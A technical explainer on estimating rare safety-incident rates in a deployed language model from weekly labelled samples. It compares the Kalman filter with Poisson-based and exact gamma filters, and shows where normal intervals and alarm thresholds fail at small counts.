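# Tracking rare safety incidents in a deployed AI model: where the Kalman filter fails and what to use instead

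## Tracking a failure rate from sampled outputs with a Kalman filter

The developer of a deployed language model can inspect only a small share of its outputs. To estimate how often the model fails in a particular way, such as presenting a guess as fact or giving unsafe advice about self-harm, the developer labels a random sample of outputs each week and counts the failures. When the weekly count rises, the developer needs to know whether the underlying failure rate has changed or the rise is due to chance in the sampling.

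The Kalman filter is the standard tool for tracking a drifting quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as a model's failure rate. It keeps a running estimate and its variance, and corrects both whenever a noisy measurement arrives. Rudolf Kalman published it in March 1960, and according to the textbook chapter *State Space Models* (2020), Apollo engineers were using it for spacecraft navigation by about 1961. Navigation suits the filter because instrument errors are roughly normal (bell-shaped) and engineers can measure their size in advance. Safety incident counts, however, are small whole numbers, often zero, and the size of their random error depends on the rate the developer wants to know.

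### From labelled outputs to a count

Each week the developer draws n outputs at random from production traffic. A judge, which is a second language model or a classifier, decides whether each output meets the written definition of a given failure. An output that does is an incident, and y is the number of incidents in the week. The unknown is the failure rate θ, the probability that a production output is an incident. (Judges make mistakes, so strictly the count tracks the rate at which the judge flags outputs.)

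If outputs fail independently and all with the same probability, y has a binomial distribution:

P(y | θ) = [n! / (y! (n − y)!)] θʸ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ

Its mean is nθ and its variance nθ(1 − θ). When θ is tiny the factor 1 − θ hardly matters, and the simpler Poisson distribution takes over, with the expected count λ = nθ as its only parameter:

P(y | λ) = e^(−λ) λʸ / y!

The Poisson mean and variance both equal λ. Replacing the binomial with the Poisson loses very little accuracy. At 250 incidents per 100,000 outputs, the binomial variance is 0.25% below the Poisson variance. Either formula, treated as a function of θ with y fixed at the observed count, is the likelihood.

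Because the variance of the count equals its mean, λ, its standard deviation is √λ and the relative error of a single week's rate is 1/√λ. That is 9% when the developer expects 125 incidents and 71% when it expects two.

### The hidden state and the two steps of a filter

Taking y/n from the latest week alone throws away all earlier weeks. Pooling every week since launch assumes that nothing has changed. A state-space model sits between the two. It has a state xₜ, the hidden quantity in week t, which here is the failure rate or its logarithm. One equation describes how the state moves and another how the data depend on it. The simplest law of motion is the random walk,

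xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where wₜ has mean zero and variance q, the drift variance. A random walk has no trend and no pull back towards an average, so the best forecast of next week's state is this week's.

Any recursive filter then alternates between predicting and updating. The prediction step takes last week's distribution of the state and spreads it out to allow for a week of drift:

p(xₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) p(xₜ₋₁ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

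The update step is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prediction by the likelihood of the new count and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

p(xₜ | y₁…yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | xₜ) p(xₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The result is the filtering distribution, which describes the current state given all data so far. The developer needs to store nothing else from the past, because the next week's calculation starts from this distribution. Between the two steps, the model also gives a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the next count. The developer can later compare this distribution with the actual count.

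For most models the integral has no closed form, but it has one when both equations are linear and both noises are normal. A normal distribution then stays normal through prediction and update, so a mean and a variance describe it completely. The Kalman filter computes these two numbers at each step.

### The Kalman recursion

Let zₜ = yₜ/n be the observed rate. The filter treats it as the true rate plus normal noise, zₜ = xₜ + vₜ, where vₜ has variance R, the measurement variance. Write mₜ and Pₜ for the mean and variance of the filtering distribution, and add a minus sign for their values before the week's data arrive. Each week then takes four lines of arithmetic:

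- Prediction: m⁻ₜ = mₜ₋₁ and P⁻ₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + q
- Gain: Kₜ = P⁻ₜ / (P⁻ₜ + R)
- Update: mₜ = m⁻ₜ + Kₜ (zₜ − m⁻ₜ)
- Variance: Pₜ = (1 − Kₜ) P⁻ₜ

Before the measurement arrives, the state and the measurement are jointly normal with covariance P⁻ₜ, and the measurement has variance P⁻ₜ + R. Observing one of two jointly normal variables shifts the mean of the other by the observed variable's deviation from its own mean, multiplied by the ratio of their covariance to the observed variable's variance. That ratio is the gain, Kₜ. The estimate moves almost all the way to the new observation when the gain is near one and hardly moves when it is near zero.

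Suppose a failure occurs about 250 times per 100,000 turns, the developer samples 50,000 turns a week, and the rate drifts each week with a standard deviation of 50 per 100,000. With rates measured per 100,000 turns, the drift variance q is 50² = 2,500. The expected weekly count is 125, with variance 125. Each incident changes the observed rate by 2 per 100,000, so the measurement variance R is 2² × 125 = 500. If the developer starts from a vague guess with a standard deviation of 100, the gain is 0.96 in the first week and 0.86 in the second, then settles at 0.854. If the current estimate is then 250 and the next sample contains 140 incidents, a rate of 280, the new estimate is 250 + 0.854 × 30, or about 276. Its standard deviation is 21, compared with 22 for the raw weekly rate, so filtering improves the estimate very little at counts this high.

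The settled value comes from setting the variance equal to itself from one week to the next, which gives

P⁻ = (q + √(q² + 4qR)) / 2.

From then on, the filter is an exponentially weighted average. Each week, it gives the new observation weight K and multiplies the weight of every older observation by 1 − K.

None of these gains or variances depends on the observed counts. Soyer (2016), in *Kalman Filtering and Sequential Bayesian Analysis*, points out that the data do not affect the posterior variance, so anyone who has q and R can compute the whole sequence beforehand. This is convenient for instruments of fixed precision, but it is a warning sign for incident counts, because the filter's stated uncertainty is the same after a week with no incidents as after a week with forty.

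### What the recursion assumes

The derivation requires four conditions. The first is linearity, which means that next week's state must be a linear function of this week's, and the expected measurement must be a linear function of the state. A sampled rate meets this condition because the expected value of y/n is θ. The condition fails if the state x is the logarithm of the rate, because the expected count is then n·exp(x), which is not linear in x.

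Both noises must also be normal for the recursion to give the exact filtering distribution. Without normality, it still gives the best estimator among those linear in the data, as Soyer notes.

The variances q and R must be known. The simple version above holds them constant, but the general filter allows them to change from week to week if the developer supplies their values in advance. The developer can work out a rough R from the sample size, but has to set q from past data or judgment.

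Finally, the noises must be independent of each other, of their own past and of the state. Counts break this condition because the measurement variance of a sampled rate, R = θ(1 − θ)/n, depends on the failure rate θ. When a small failure rate doubles, R nearly doubles too.

### Failure rates in real traffic

How much these conditions matter depends on how large real incident counts are, and the best public evidence on that comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method for forecasting a model's failure rates before its release. The researchers took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used judges to count incidents among the replies. After release, they ran the same judges on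 the new model's real traffic, which produced the measurements relevant here.

The rates come from about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation, with a separate prompt for each of 20 categories. The rates cover only part of the models' traffic, because the sample leaves out enterprise and API customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

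Within that slice the rates differ enormously. For GPT-5.4 the judges flagged concealed uncertainty (the model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain) in 246.8 of every 100,000 turns, and unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7. Some categories barely moved over the four models and others swung widely, as these production rates per 100,000 turns from Williams and colleagues show:

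| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The extremism row needs care because GPT-5's rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is one incident in a million turns. That rate can hardly be based on more than one or two incidents, and the 18-fold rise to GPT-5.1 is calculated from it.

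Rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared the variation within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the biggest shifts still came with new models. They warn that OpenAI updated system prompts (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and made other adjustments during these deployments, which confounds the comparison. This matters little to a developer who wants to track the failure rate of the whole product, whatever causes it to change. Counting noise is a bigger problem. If GPT-5's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly, there would be about 14,000 a week, and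 at 5.6 per 100,000 a week's sample would contain fewer than one self-harm incident on average. Measured weekly rates for such a category vary by large factors even if θ never changes, and the filter is meant to separate this noise from real changes in θ.

A random walk predicts that the next model's failure rate will equal the previous model's. Williams and colleagues had expected their simulation to outperform this naive forecast. It did so in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed by less. The naive forecast is thus hard to beat while a failure rate holds steady, but it does poorly when the rate changes a lot.

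### Scoring and smoothing rare rates

The study also supplies three tools for working with rare counts. One is a scoring rule. For a forecast rate p and K incidents in N sampled turns, the binomial negative log-likelihood is

NLL(p; K, N) = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)].

A lower score is better, and the true rate has the lowest average score over repeated samples. Up to a constant, the score is the negative logarithm of the binomial likelihood, so the quantity a filter uses to update its estimate can also grade its forecasts. Williams and colleagues divide the score by N and average it over categories, which gives rare failures almost no weight. In the comparison with the naive forecast, the difference in score was about 700 times as large for fabricated facts as for self-harm. Anyone who compares filters this way should therefore report the rare categories separately.

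A forecast of exactly zero would incur an infinite penalty at the first incident. To prevent this the authors use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N by

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

This is the posterior mean of the rate under a Beta(½, ½) prior, and in effect it adds half an incident to the sample. That adds 0.07 per 100,000 to the estimate from 700,000 turns, which is negligible, but 1 per 100,000 to the estimate from a weekly sample of 50,000. If the true rate is 0.2 per 100,000, every week with no incidents would then produce an estimate five times the true rate.

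The third tool is a detectable-incidence threshold, the lowest rate at which an audit would almost surely notice a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, and they allow a 5% chance of error shared among up to ten new kinds, or 0.5% for each. The threshold θ* is then the smallest rate with

P(Binomial(N, θ*) < 10) ≤ 0.005.

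To be nearly certain of seeing at least ten incidents, a sample needs an expected count of about 20. For 700,000 turns, that is a rate of 2.86 incidents per 100,000 turns. For 50,000 turns, it is about 40 per 100,000.

Looser standards can be met at lower incident rates. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) requires only a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, which takes an expected count of three. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), deployment simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000.

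### A running example

In a simple example, a developer samples 50,000 assistant turns a week and tracks three kinds of failure, whose rates start at 250, 4 and 0.2 per 100,000. These rates resemble those in the data for concealed uncertainty in GPT-5.4, self-harm content, and extremism at its rarest, respectively.

| Rate per 100,000 | Expected weekly count (λ) | Chance of a week with no incidents | Settled Kalman gain |
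|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | practically 0 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.06 |

In each case the log of the rate, xₜ, follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.2 a week, so q = 0.04 on the log scale. The rate typically moves up or down by about 20% a week, whatever its level. For the most common failure, that is the drift of 50 per 100,000 in the calculation above. The count is Poisson with mean n·exp(xₜ). The gains in the last column come from the Kalman formula, with q and R set to match each starting rate. At a gain of 0.06, the estimate is effectively an average over about 16 weeks.

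The value 0.2 is an assumption, though a plausible one. Williams and colleagues list production rates under all four models for nine disallowed-content categories. This gives 27 changes between successive models, with a median factor of 1.5, and the midpoints of the sampling windows are six to ten weeks apart. A random walk with a weekly standard deviation of 0.2 produces a median change of the same factor in nine weeks. Some of the observed change is counting noise and some of it arrived suddenly with a new model, so the match should not count as an estimate of q.

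Statisticians have studied the model itself extensively. For example, *Gradient-based filtering under misspecification* (2025) simulates Poisson counts with a drifting log mean, for drifts of up to 0.5 per step.

No published work appears to have tested Kalman filters on an AI developer's own incident counts. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats the risk of a deployed AI system as a hidden state and derives bounds on false alarms and detection delay from a one-dimensional Kalman filter, but the framework has not yet been validated experimentally. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) applies an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear models, to an AI agent's trust score. Because that score is continuous, normally distributed noise is much easier to justify than it is for counts.

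The closest thing to a test of this method is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 75 press-reported incidents with autonomous vehicles over 128 months. No month had more than four incidents, and 57% of months had none. One of the forecasting models was an ARIMA(0,1,1), which makes the same forecasts as a Kalman filter for a random walk once the gain has settled. Its fitted coefficient of −0.954 corresponds to a gain of 0.046. The model forecast 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. About a quarter of that interval is below zero, which is impossible for a count. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such data call for models made for counts.

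## What the Kalman filter still gets right when the data are counts

The forecast that Abraham and colleagues fitted to autonomous-vehicle incidents had a reasonable centre but an impossible lower limit, which is typical of a Kalman filter applied to counts. The filter's estimate depends only on means and variances, which counts also have, but its intervals assume a normal distribution, which small counts do not follow.

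### Three senses in which a filter can be valid

A filter is unbiased if its errors average to zero. It is the best linear filter if no other weighted sum of the counts, plus a constant, has a smaller mean squared error. Its probabilities are correct if the distribution it reports is the true filtering distribution, so that, given the counts so far, a 95% interval contains the failure rate with probability 95%.

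Normality matters only for correct probabilities, but writers often treat it as a condition for using the filter at all. In *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, Uhlmann and Julier (2022) collected 13 published passages that a newcomer could read that way, and they blame how textbooks teach the subject. Kalman's 1960 paper used a geometric argument (orthogonal projection) to minimise squared error, and assumed normal noise only in a corollary. In 1964, Ho and Lee derived the same equations from Bayes' rule, assuming normal noise, and most textbooks now follow them.

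Uhlmann and Julier also point out that, without normality, the filter gives the expected squared error of its estimate but not the probability that the truth lies within a given distance of it. A developer who knows only the variance has to use Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees 95% coverage only for an interval of 4.5 standard deviations on each side, compared with two for a normal distribution. For a failure with an expected count of two a week, such an interval would run from below zero to more than double the estimate.

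### Why the best measurement variance is the expected count

The algebra is simplest with the expected count λ as the state. For a weekly sample of 50,000 turns, the rate per 100,000 is 2λ. Let m⁻ and P⁻ be the mean and variance of λ before the week's count y arrives, and write the count as its expected value plus noise, y = λ + (y − λ). The noise has variance λ, so it depends on the state, which the usual derivation of the filter forbids. But it is uncorrelated with the state:

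E[(λ − m⁻)(y − λ)] = E[(λ − m⁻) · E(y − λ | λ)] = 0

The inner expectation is zero because a Poisson count has mean λ, whatever λ is. A higher rate increases the variance of the noise but leaves its mean at zero. Ebeigbe, Berry and colleagues (2020) used this lemma to build a filter for hospital case counts in *Poisson Kalman filter for disease surveillance*.

A Kalman update with gain K gives the estimate m = m⁻ + K(y − m⁻). Its error is

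λ − m = (1 − K)(λ − m⁻) − K(y − λ).

Both terms have mean zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed gain. This guarantee is weak, because even a filter with a gain of zero, which ignores the data, is unbiased if its starting value is right on average. If the starting value is wrong, each week's update multiplies the bias by 1 − K. At the settled gain of 0.25 for the self-harm category in the running example, 6% of the initial bias remains after ten weeks. At the gain of 0.06 for the rarest category, more than half remains. The guarantee also holds only on average over every path the failure rate might take, so the estimate still lags behind the rate after a rise.

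Choosing the gain well requires the squared error. Because the two error terms are uncorrelated, their cross-product drops out:

J(K) = (1 − K)² P⁻ + K² R, where R = E[(y − λ)²]

For a given λ the expected square of the noise is λ, so its overall average is R = E[λ] = m⁻. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + m⁻).

This is the ordinary Kalman gain with the measurement variance set to the expected count. If 50,000 turns are sampled and the rate is measured in incidents per 100,000 turns, the measurement variance R is twice the predicted rate. For example, R is 8 when the predicted rate is 4.

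The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the Poisson distribution. If incidents are overdispersed, the same argument holds with a larger R, provided the variance is finite. The derivation still requires linearity, so the result does not cover a filter that tracks the logarithm of the rate.

R should also come from the predicted count rather than the observed one, because using the observed count gives low counts too much weight and high counts too little, which biases the filter downward. Suppose the developer expects two incidents, with P⁻ = 0.65, and sets R equal to the observed count. In a week with no incidents, R is 0 and the gain is one, so the estimate falls to zero. In a week with six, the gain is only 0.10, and the estimate rises to just 2.4. Ebeigbe and colleagues note that an early model of the COVID-19 epidemic also based its measurement variance on the observed cases,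 making it proportional to their square, and that the modelers suggested the observed cases themselves as an alternative.

### How much the restriction to linear filters costs

The Kalman filter is optimal among linear estimators, but Uhlmann and Julier leave out that restriction when they call it optimal. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) states that when the noise is not normal, a nonlinear estimator may have a smaller squared error. *Goggin's corrected Kalman Filter* (2025) adds that the best filter can then be substantially more complex.

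Suppose a new release has a 10% chance of tripling the expected weekly count from 2 to 6 and a 90% chance of leaving it at 2. The expected count then has a prior mean of 2.4 and a prior variance of 1.44, and the best linear gain is 0.375.

| Incidents in the week | Best linear estimate of λ | Exact posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 4.39 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 5.97 |

The linear estimate after a week with no incidents is 1.5, although λ can only be 2 or 6. Averaged over all possible counts, the mean squared error is 0.90 for the linear estimate and 0.75 for the exact one, so the linear filter's error is about 20% higher. This example was chosen to be difficult for the linear filter because the prior has two separate peaks. The difference is much smaller for a rate that drifts gradually.

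### The Poisson Kalman filter

Ebeigbe and colleagues call their method the Poisson Kalman filter. It tracks several hidden quantities at once, but for a single expected count that follows a random walk it is the ordinary recursion with two additions. After the prediction step, the filter sets the measurement variance to the forecast count, but never below 0.1:

Rₜ = max(0.1, m⁻ₜ)

It then computes the gain and updates the mean and variance as usual, and finally replaces any negative estimate by zero.

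The new measurement variance, R, is the only substantial change. In the theorem behind it, the optimal R is the expected count at the true state. That count is unknown, so Ebeigbe and colleagues substitute the forecast, and they acknowledge in an appendix to the preprint that the resulting filter is suboptimal. The substitution also makes the gain depend on earlier counts, so the estimate is no longer a linear function of the data, and the proofs of unbiasedness and optimality do not strictly cover it.

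For a single update, the problem is smaller than the theorem suggests, because the derivation above averages over the unknown λ and needs only its prior mean, which the developer has. Over many weeks, however, a filter that is truly linear in all the counts must fix its gains in advance, so it has to use the mean that λ had before any data arrived. For a random walk, that mean is the starting value, however far the estimate has since moved. Such a filter has the smallest average error over all the paths the rate could have taken. But a developer whose expected count has climbed from 2 to 10 cares only about that path, where R = 2 is far too small.

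The clip at zero never changes the estimate in this one-dimensional version, because the new estimate is a weighted average of the forecast and the count, neither of which is negative. The clip is needed when a filter tracks several linked quantities, because a surprise in one can push the estimate of another below zero.

The floor of 0.1 on R does matter. Ebeigbe and colleagues added it because the filter can become numerically unstable when R is close to zero, and they advise choosing a value that is small relative to the average expected count. In the running example, the rarest failure has an expected count of 0.1 a week, the same as the floor. Each week without an incident lowers the estimate by about 6%, so after eleven such weeks in a row, which have a one in three chance of happening at this rate, the estimate is 0.05. The floor then makes R twice what it should be and cuts the gain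 from about 0.12 to 0.06. But removing the floor would let a single incident raise the estimate too far. If the estimate drifts down to 0.01 while P⁻ stays near its usual 0.0065, the gain is 0.39, and one incident lifts the estimate to 0.40, four times the rate the example started from.

### The simulated evidence

Ebeigbe and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated model of newborn infections in Uganda. Infants move between four groups: susceptible, infected, recovered, and hydrocephalic (with fluid build-up in the brain, which can follow an infection). The filter receives only the daily hospital cases from the infected and hydrocephalic groups. These cases average roughly 26 and 18 a day at the model's equilibrium.

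The comparison was with a Kalman filter whose measurement variance was fixed at the average expected count over the simulation, which is the best constant choice. When many infants were ill, this filter underestimated the noise and followed the daily counts too closely. Over a million steps, the Poisson version had the lower root mean squared error for the infected and hydrocephalic groups, and its advantage grew with the size of the random changes in the state. The filters did about equally well for the two groups that produce no hospital cases. An "oracle" version that calculated the measurement variance R from the true state was hardly any better than the one that used the forecast, which is good evidence that using the forecast loses little accuracy at these counts.

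The evidence is weaker for rare safety incidents, because the Poisson distribution is fairly close to normal at 18 to 26 cases a day. The simulated data also came from the model that the filters assumed, with all its parameters known.

A separate run, using an extended version of the filter for a nonlinear model with contagion, did reach low counts by cutting the reporting rates by a factor of 1,000. Of 1,000 simulated days, 624 had no infected cases and 908 had no hydrocephalic ones, which corresponds to average counts of roughly 0.5 and 0.1 a day. The authors judged that the filter still made effective use of the data. They also checked how often the true value fell outside a band of two standard deviations around the estimate, which should happen on about 10 of 200 days. At the low reporting rate it never did, so the band was probably too wide. A floor of 0.1 on the variance would widen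 the band when expected counts are this small. The rival filter's band was too narrow, but its measurement variance came from the equilibrium before the contagion started, which made it a weak baseline.

### Two earlier solutions

Models whose measurement variance depends on the state are older than the Poisson Kalman filter. Zehnwirth (1988), in *A Generalization of the Kalman Filter for Models With State-Dependent Observation Variance*, derived the best linear filter for these models and applied it to Poisson counts. When the expected count follows a random walk, his filter settles into a form of exponential smoothing. According to Ebeigbe and colleagues, his filter keeps R fixed, whereas theirs updates it from the current estimate.

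An exact solution also exists for one special law of motion. *Discrete Time Filters for Doubly Stochastic Poisson Processes* (Manton, Krishnamurthy and Elliott, 1999) makes the expected count proportional to the square of a normally distributed state, so the expected count can never be negative. The state's filtering distribution is then a polynomial multiplied by a normal curve, and each incident adds at most one coefficient to the polynomial. Ebeigbe and colleagues object that the number of stored values grows very quickly. This is true for a failure with 125 incidents a week, which can add as many as 6,500 coefficients a year. A failure with 0.1 incidents a week adds only about five a year, so the exact filter stores the fewest values for the rare failures that the Kalman filter handles worst.

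In a simulated run of 20 periods, with a long-run average of about 1.8 events per period, the exact filter had about 45% less squared error than the raw counts, an improvement of 2.6 decibels. An approximation that takes less computation and keeps only a fourth-degree polynomial had 40% less, or 2.2 decibels. In a run of 100 periods, the approximation's advantage over the raw counts shrank to 0.7 decibels. Manton and colleagues did not include a Kalman filter in these comparisons, so the runs do not measure how much accuracy the Kalman filter loses by being inexact.

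### One update compared with the exact answer

For a single week, the Kalman filter can be checked against an exact calculation. Take the self-harm category of the running example, with an expected count of two a week. Once the filter has settled, its variance before each new count is P⁻ = 0.65. Suppose the true prior distribution of λ is a gamma distribution, a skewed curve on the positive numbers, with this mean and variance. Its density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ), where

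b = 2/0.65 = 3.08 and a = 2b = 6.15.

The Poisson likelihood of a count y is proportional to λʸe^(−λ). Multiplying it by a gamma prior with shape a and rate b gives another gamma distribution, with shape a + y and rate b + 1. Its mean is (a + y)/(b + 1) and its variance is (a + y)/(b + 1)². With a variance of 0.65 before the update and a measurement noise variance of R = 2, the Kalman filter has a gain of 0.65/2.65 = 0.245.

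| | No incidents | Six incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean | 1.51 | 2.98 |
| Kalman mean | 1.51 | 2.98 |
| Exact variance | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Kalman variance | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The means agree exactly, and they would for any other count. The exact mean rises by 1/(b + 1) = 0.245 with each incident, which is the Kalman gain. No nonlinear estimator can improve on the filter here, because the posterior mean has the smallest squared error of all estimators. (A developer who wants to minimise the absolute error needs the posterior median, which is about 0.08 lower in both columns.)

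The variances disagree because the true uncertainty depends on the count. Dytso and Poor (2019), in *Estimation in Poisson Noise*, give a formula for it that holds under any prior:

Var(λ | y) = E[λ | y] · (E[λ | y + 1] − E[λ | y])

The variance is the posterior mean multiplied by the amount by which one more incident would raise that mean. Under a gamma prior, this amount is always K, so the exact variance is K times the posterior mean. The Kalman filter reports (1 − K)P⁻, which equals K times the prior mean. Posterior means average out to the prior mean over all possible counts, so the Kalman variance of 0.49 is the average of the exact variances, weighted by the probability of each count. (It is not the midpoint of 0.37 and 0.73, because a week with no incidents has a probability of 18% and a week with six only 2%.)

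The filter's stated uncertainty is therefore right on average but wrong in nearly every week. The error is most serious after a high count, when a developer is most likely to act on the estimate. After six incidents, the filter's 95% interval for λ is 1.6 to 4.4, while the exact interval is 1.5 to 4.9. λ has about a 7% chance of being above the filter's upper limit, instead of the intended 2.5%.

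### Why the agreement fades after the first week

The means match exactly only if the prior is gamma. Dytso and Poor proved that the posterior mean under Poisson noise is a straight line in the count only if the prior is gamma and there are no background counts. A low, steady rate of false positives from the judge would count as background. Barnes, Dytso and Poor (2025), in *Linearity-Inducing Priors for Poisson Parameter Estimation Under $L^1$ Loss*, restate the result and show that a line with slope K and intercept c requires a gamma prior with a = c/K and b = (1 − K)/K. Setting K = 0.245 and c = 1.51 in these formulas gives the prior used in the example.

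After the first update the distribution is still gamma, but then the rate drifts for a week. Adding a normal random change to a gamma variable, or multiplying it by a log-normal one, gives a variable that is no longer gamma. Some other drift rules preserve the gamma form, and fast count filters use them, but with these two the exact posterior mean is a slightly curved function of the count from the second week on. Dytso and Poor also showed that if the posterior mean is nearly linear, the prior must be close to a gamma distribution.

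The wrong variance causes a second discrepancy, because it feeds into the next gain. In the example, let the drift add a variance of 0.16 to λ over the week, which is the value behind the settled figure of 0.65. The best linear gain for the second week then depends on what happened in the first:

| First week | Exact variance before second count | Best gain | Kalman gain, R = 2 | Poisson Kalman gain |
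|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Six incidents | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Here the constant gain is closer to the best gain than the Poisson Kalman filter's is. After six incidents, that filter correctly raises R from 2 to 2.98, but it carries forward the average variance of 0.49 when the exact variance is 0.73. Because it adjusts R but not the variance, it changes the gain too much. If the drift is proportional to the rate, as in the running example, the best gain moves in the opposite direction to the filter's, and is 0.24 after no incidents and 0.28 after six. When drift supplies most of P⁻, the variance carried forward hardly matters, which fits the finding by Ebeigbe and colleagues that their filter helped most when the state was noisiest.

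These differences add little error to the estimate, because its squared error changes slowly near the best gain. Even the Poisson Kalman gains in the table raise the squared error by less than 2%. The reported variance is off by much more. After a first week with six incidents, the Poisson Kalman filter reports a variance of 0.53 for its second-week estimate, while the expected squared error of that estimate is 0.70.

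## Where the normal approximation fails at small counts

The filters compared so far set the measurement variance R from a forecast, and at two incidents a week their estimates were close to the best possible. The errors are larger when a developer sets R from the week's own count, or sets intervals and alarms by treating the filter's mean and variance as those of a normal distribution. The size of these errors depends on the expected count, so sampling more outputs helps only by raising that count.

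### A week with no incidents

When a filter takes R from the observed count, its estimate drops to zero after a week with no incidents, as the previous section showed. Using the textbook standard error of an observed rate θ̂ = y/n, which is √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), has the same effect. The filter's new variance, (1 − K)P⁻, is also zero, which amounts to complete certainty that the model never fails in this way. For the rarest failure in the running example, this happens in nine weeks out of ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same problem in benchmark scores, where a model that answers every question correctly, or every question wrongly, gets a standard error of zero.

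In a filter, the error persists after the week that caused it. After the collapse, the variance before the next count consists of drift alone, which is 0.16 for the self-harm category when the state is the expected count. Suppose each of the next four weeks brings two incidents, which is the true average. The gain in the first week is only 0.07, and the estimate climbs from zero to 0.15, 0.40, 0.68 and 0.95, still less than half the true value. For the rarest failure, the drift variance is 0.0004. One incident after an empty week therefore raises the estimate from zero to only 0.0004, and the next empty week returns it to zero, so this filter would never register the failure.

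A common fix is to set R to one when the count is zero, so that R = max(y, 1). This prevents the collapse but not the downward bias from using observed counts to set R. If the rate is constant and the filter starts from a vague guess, its estimate is a weighted mean of all past counts with weights 1/R. Mighell derived the limit of this mean in *Parameter Estimation in Astronomy with Poisson-Distributed Data. I. The Chi-Square-Gamma Statistic*. For true means above about 3, the limit is roughly one count too low. For a true mean of 2, his formula gives 1.36, an error of 32% that more data does not remove.

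### Intervals that reach below zero

When R is taken from the forecast, the settled filter's estimate for the rarest failure is about 0.1 incidents a week, with a standard deviation of 0.078. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25, and a tenth of the normal distribution lies below zero.

The forecast of the next count is worse because it adds the counting noise. Its variance is P⁻ + R = 0.107, so the 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.74. Zero is the only possible count in that range, and the filter assigns 38% of its probability to negative counts. King and Kowal (2021), in *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts*, call such a normal model "data-incoherent" because its forecasts include values that counts cannot take.

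At the running example's drift of 20% a week, the interval for the expected count extends below zero when that count is under about 0.5. The interval for the next observed count extends below zero when the expected count is under about six. The self-harm category lies between these two thresholds. Its interval for the expected count, 0.6 to 3.4, stays above zero, but its interval for the next observed count, −1.2 to 5.2, includes impossible negative values.

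Cutting the interval off at zero fixes the lower end but doesn't change the upper end, which matters more for safety. For the rarest failure, the filter's normal interval has an upper limit of 0.25. This is too low, because a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.30.

### Too little probability in the upper tail

Factories have long used a simple alarm for counts of defects. It fires when a count falls outside λ ± 3√λ, where λ is the mean count. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) illustrates the alarm with artificial data at a mean of 2. If counts followed a normal distribution, they would exceed the upper limit by chance 0.135% of the time.

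For λ = 2 the upper limit is 6.24, so seven or more incidents set off the alarm. The Poisson probability of this is 0.45%, over three times the nominal figure. With weekly checks, a developer would get a false alarm about every four years on average, instead of the expected 14.

The cause is skewness. A Poisson distribution has skewness 1/√λ, which is 0.09 at an expected count of 125, 0.71 at 2 and 3.2 at 0.1. To a first approximation, skewness adds

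(z² − 1) φ(z) / (6√λ)

to the probability of exceeding the mean by z standard deviations, where φ is the standard normal density. At z = 3 this is 0.59%/√λ. The addition equals the nominal 0.135% at an expected count of about 19, so the false-alarm rate there is double what it should be. Because the addition shrinks only with the square root of λ, some error remains even for the most common failure. At an expected count of 125 the alarm needs 159 incidents and fires by chance in 0.19% of weeks.

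These figures assume that the developer knows the rate. A filter also has to include the uncertainty in its estimate of the rate, which puts the limit for the self-harm category at 2 + 3√2.65, or 6.9, so the count must again reach seven to exceed it. If the expected count follows the gamma distribution from the exact calculation in the previous section, the probability of seven or more incidents is 1.4%, ten times the nominal probability. Widening the limit by the right variance is not enough, because uncertainty about the rate also makes the distribution of the next count more skewed.

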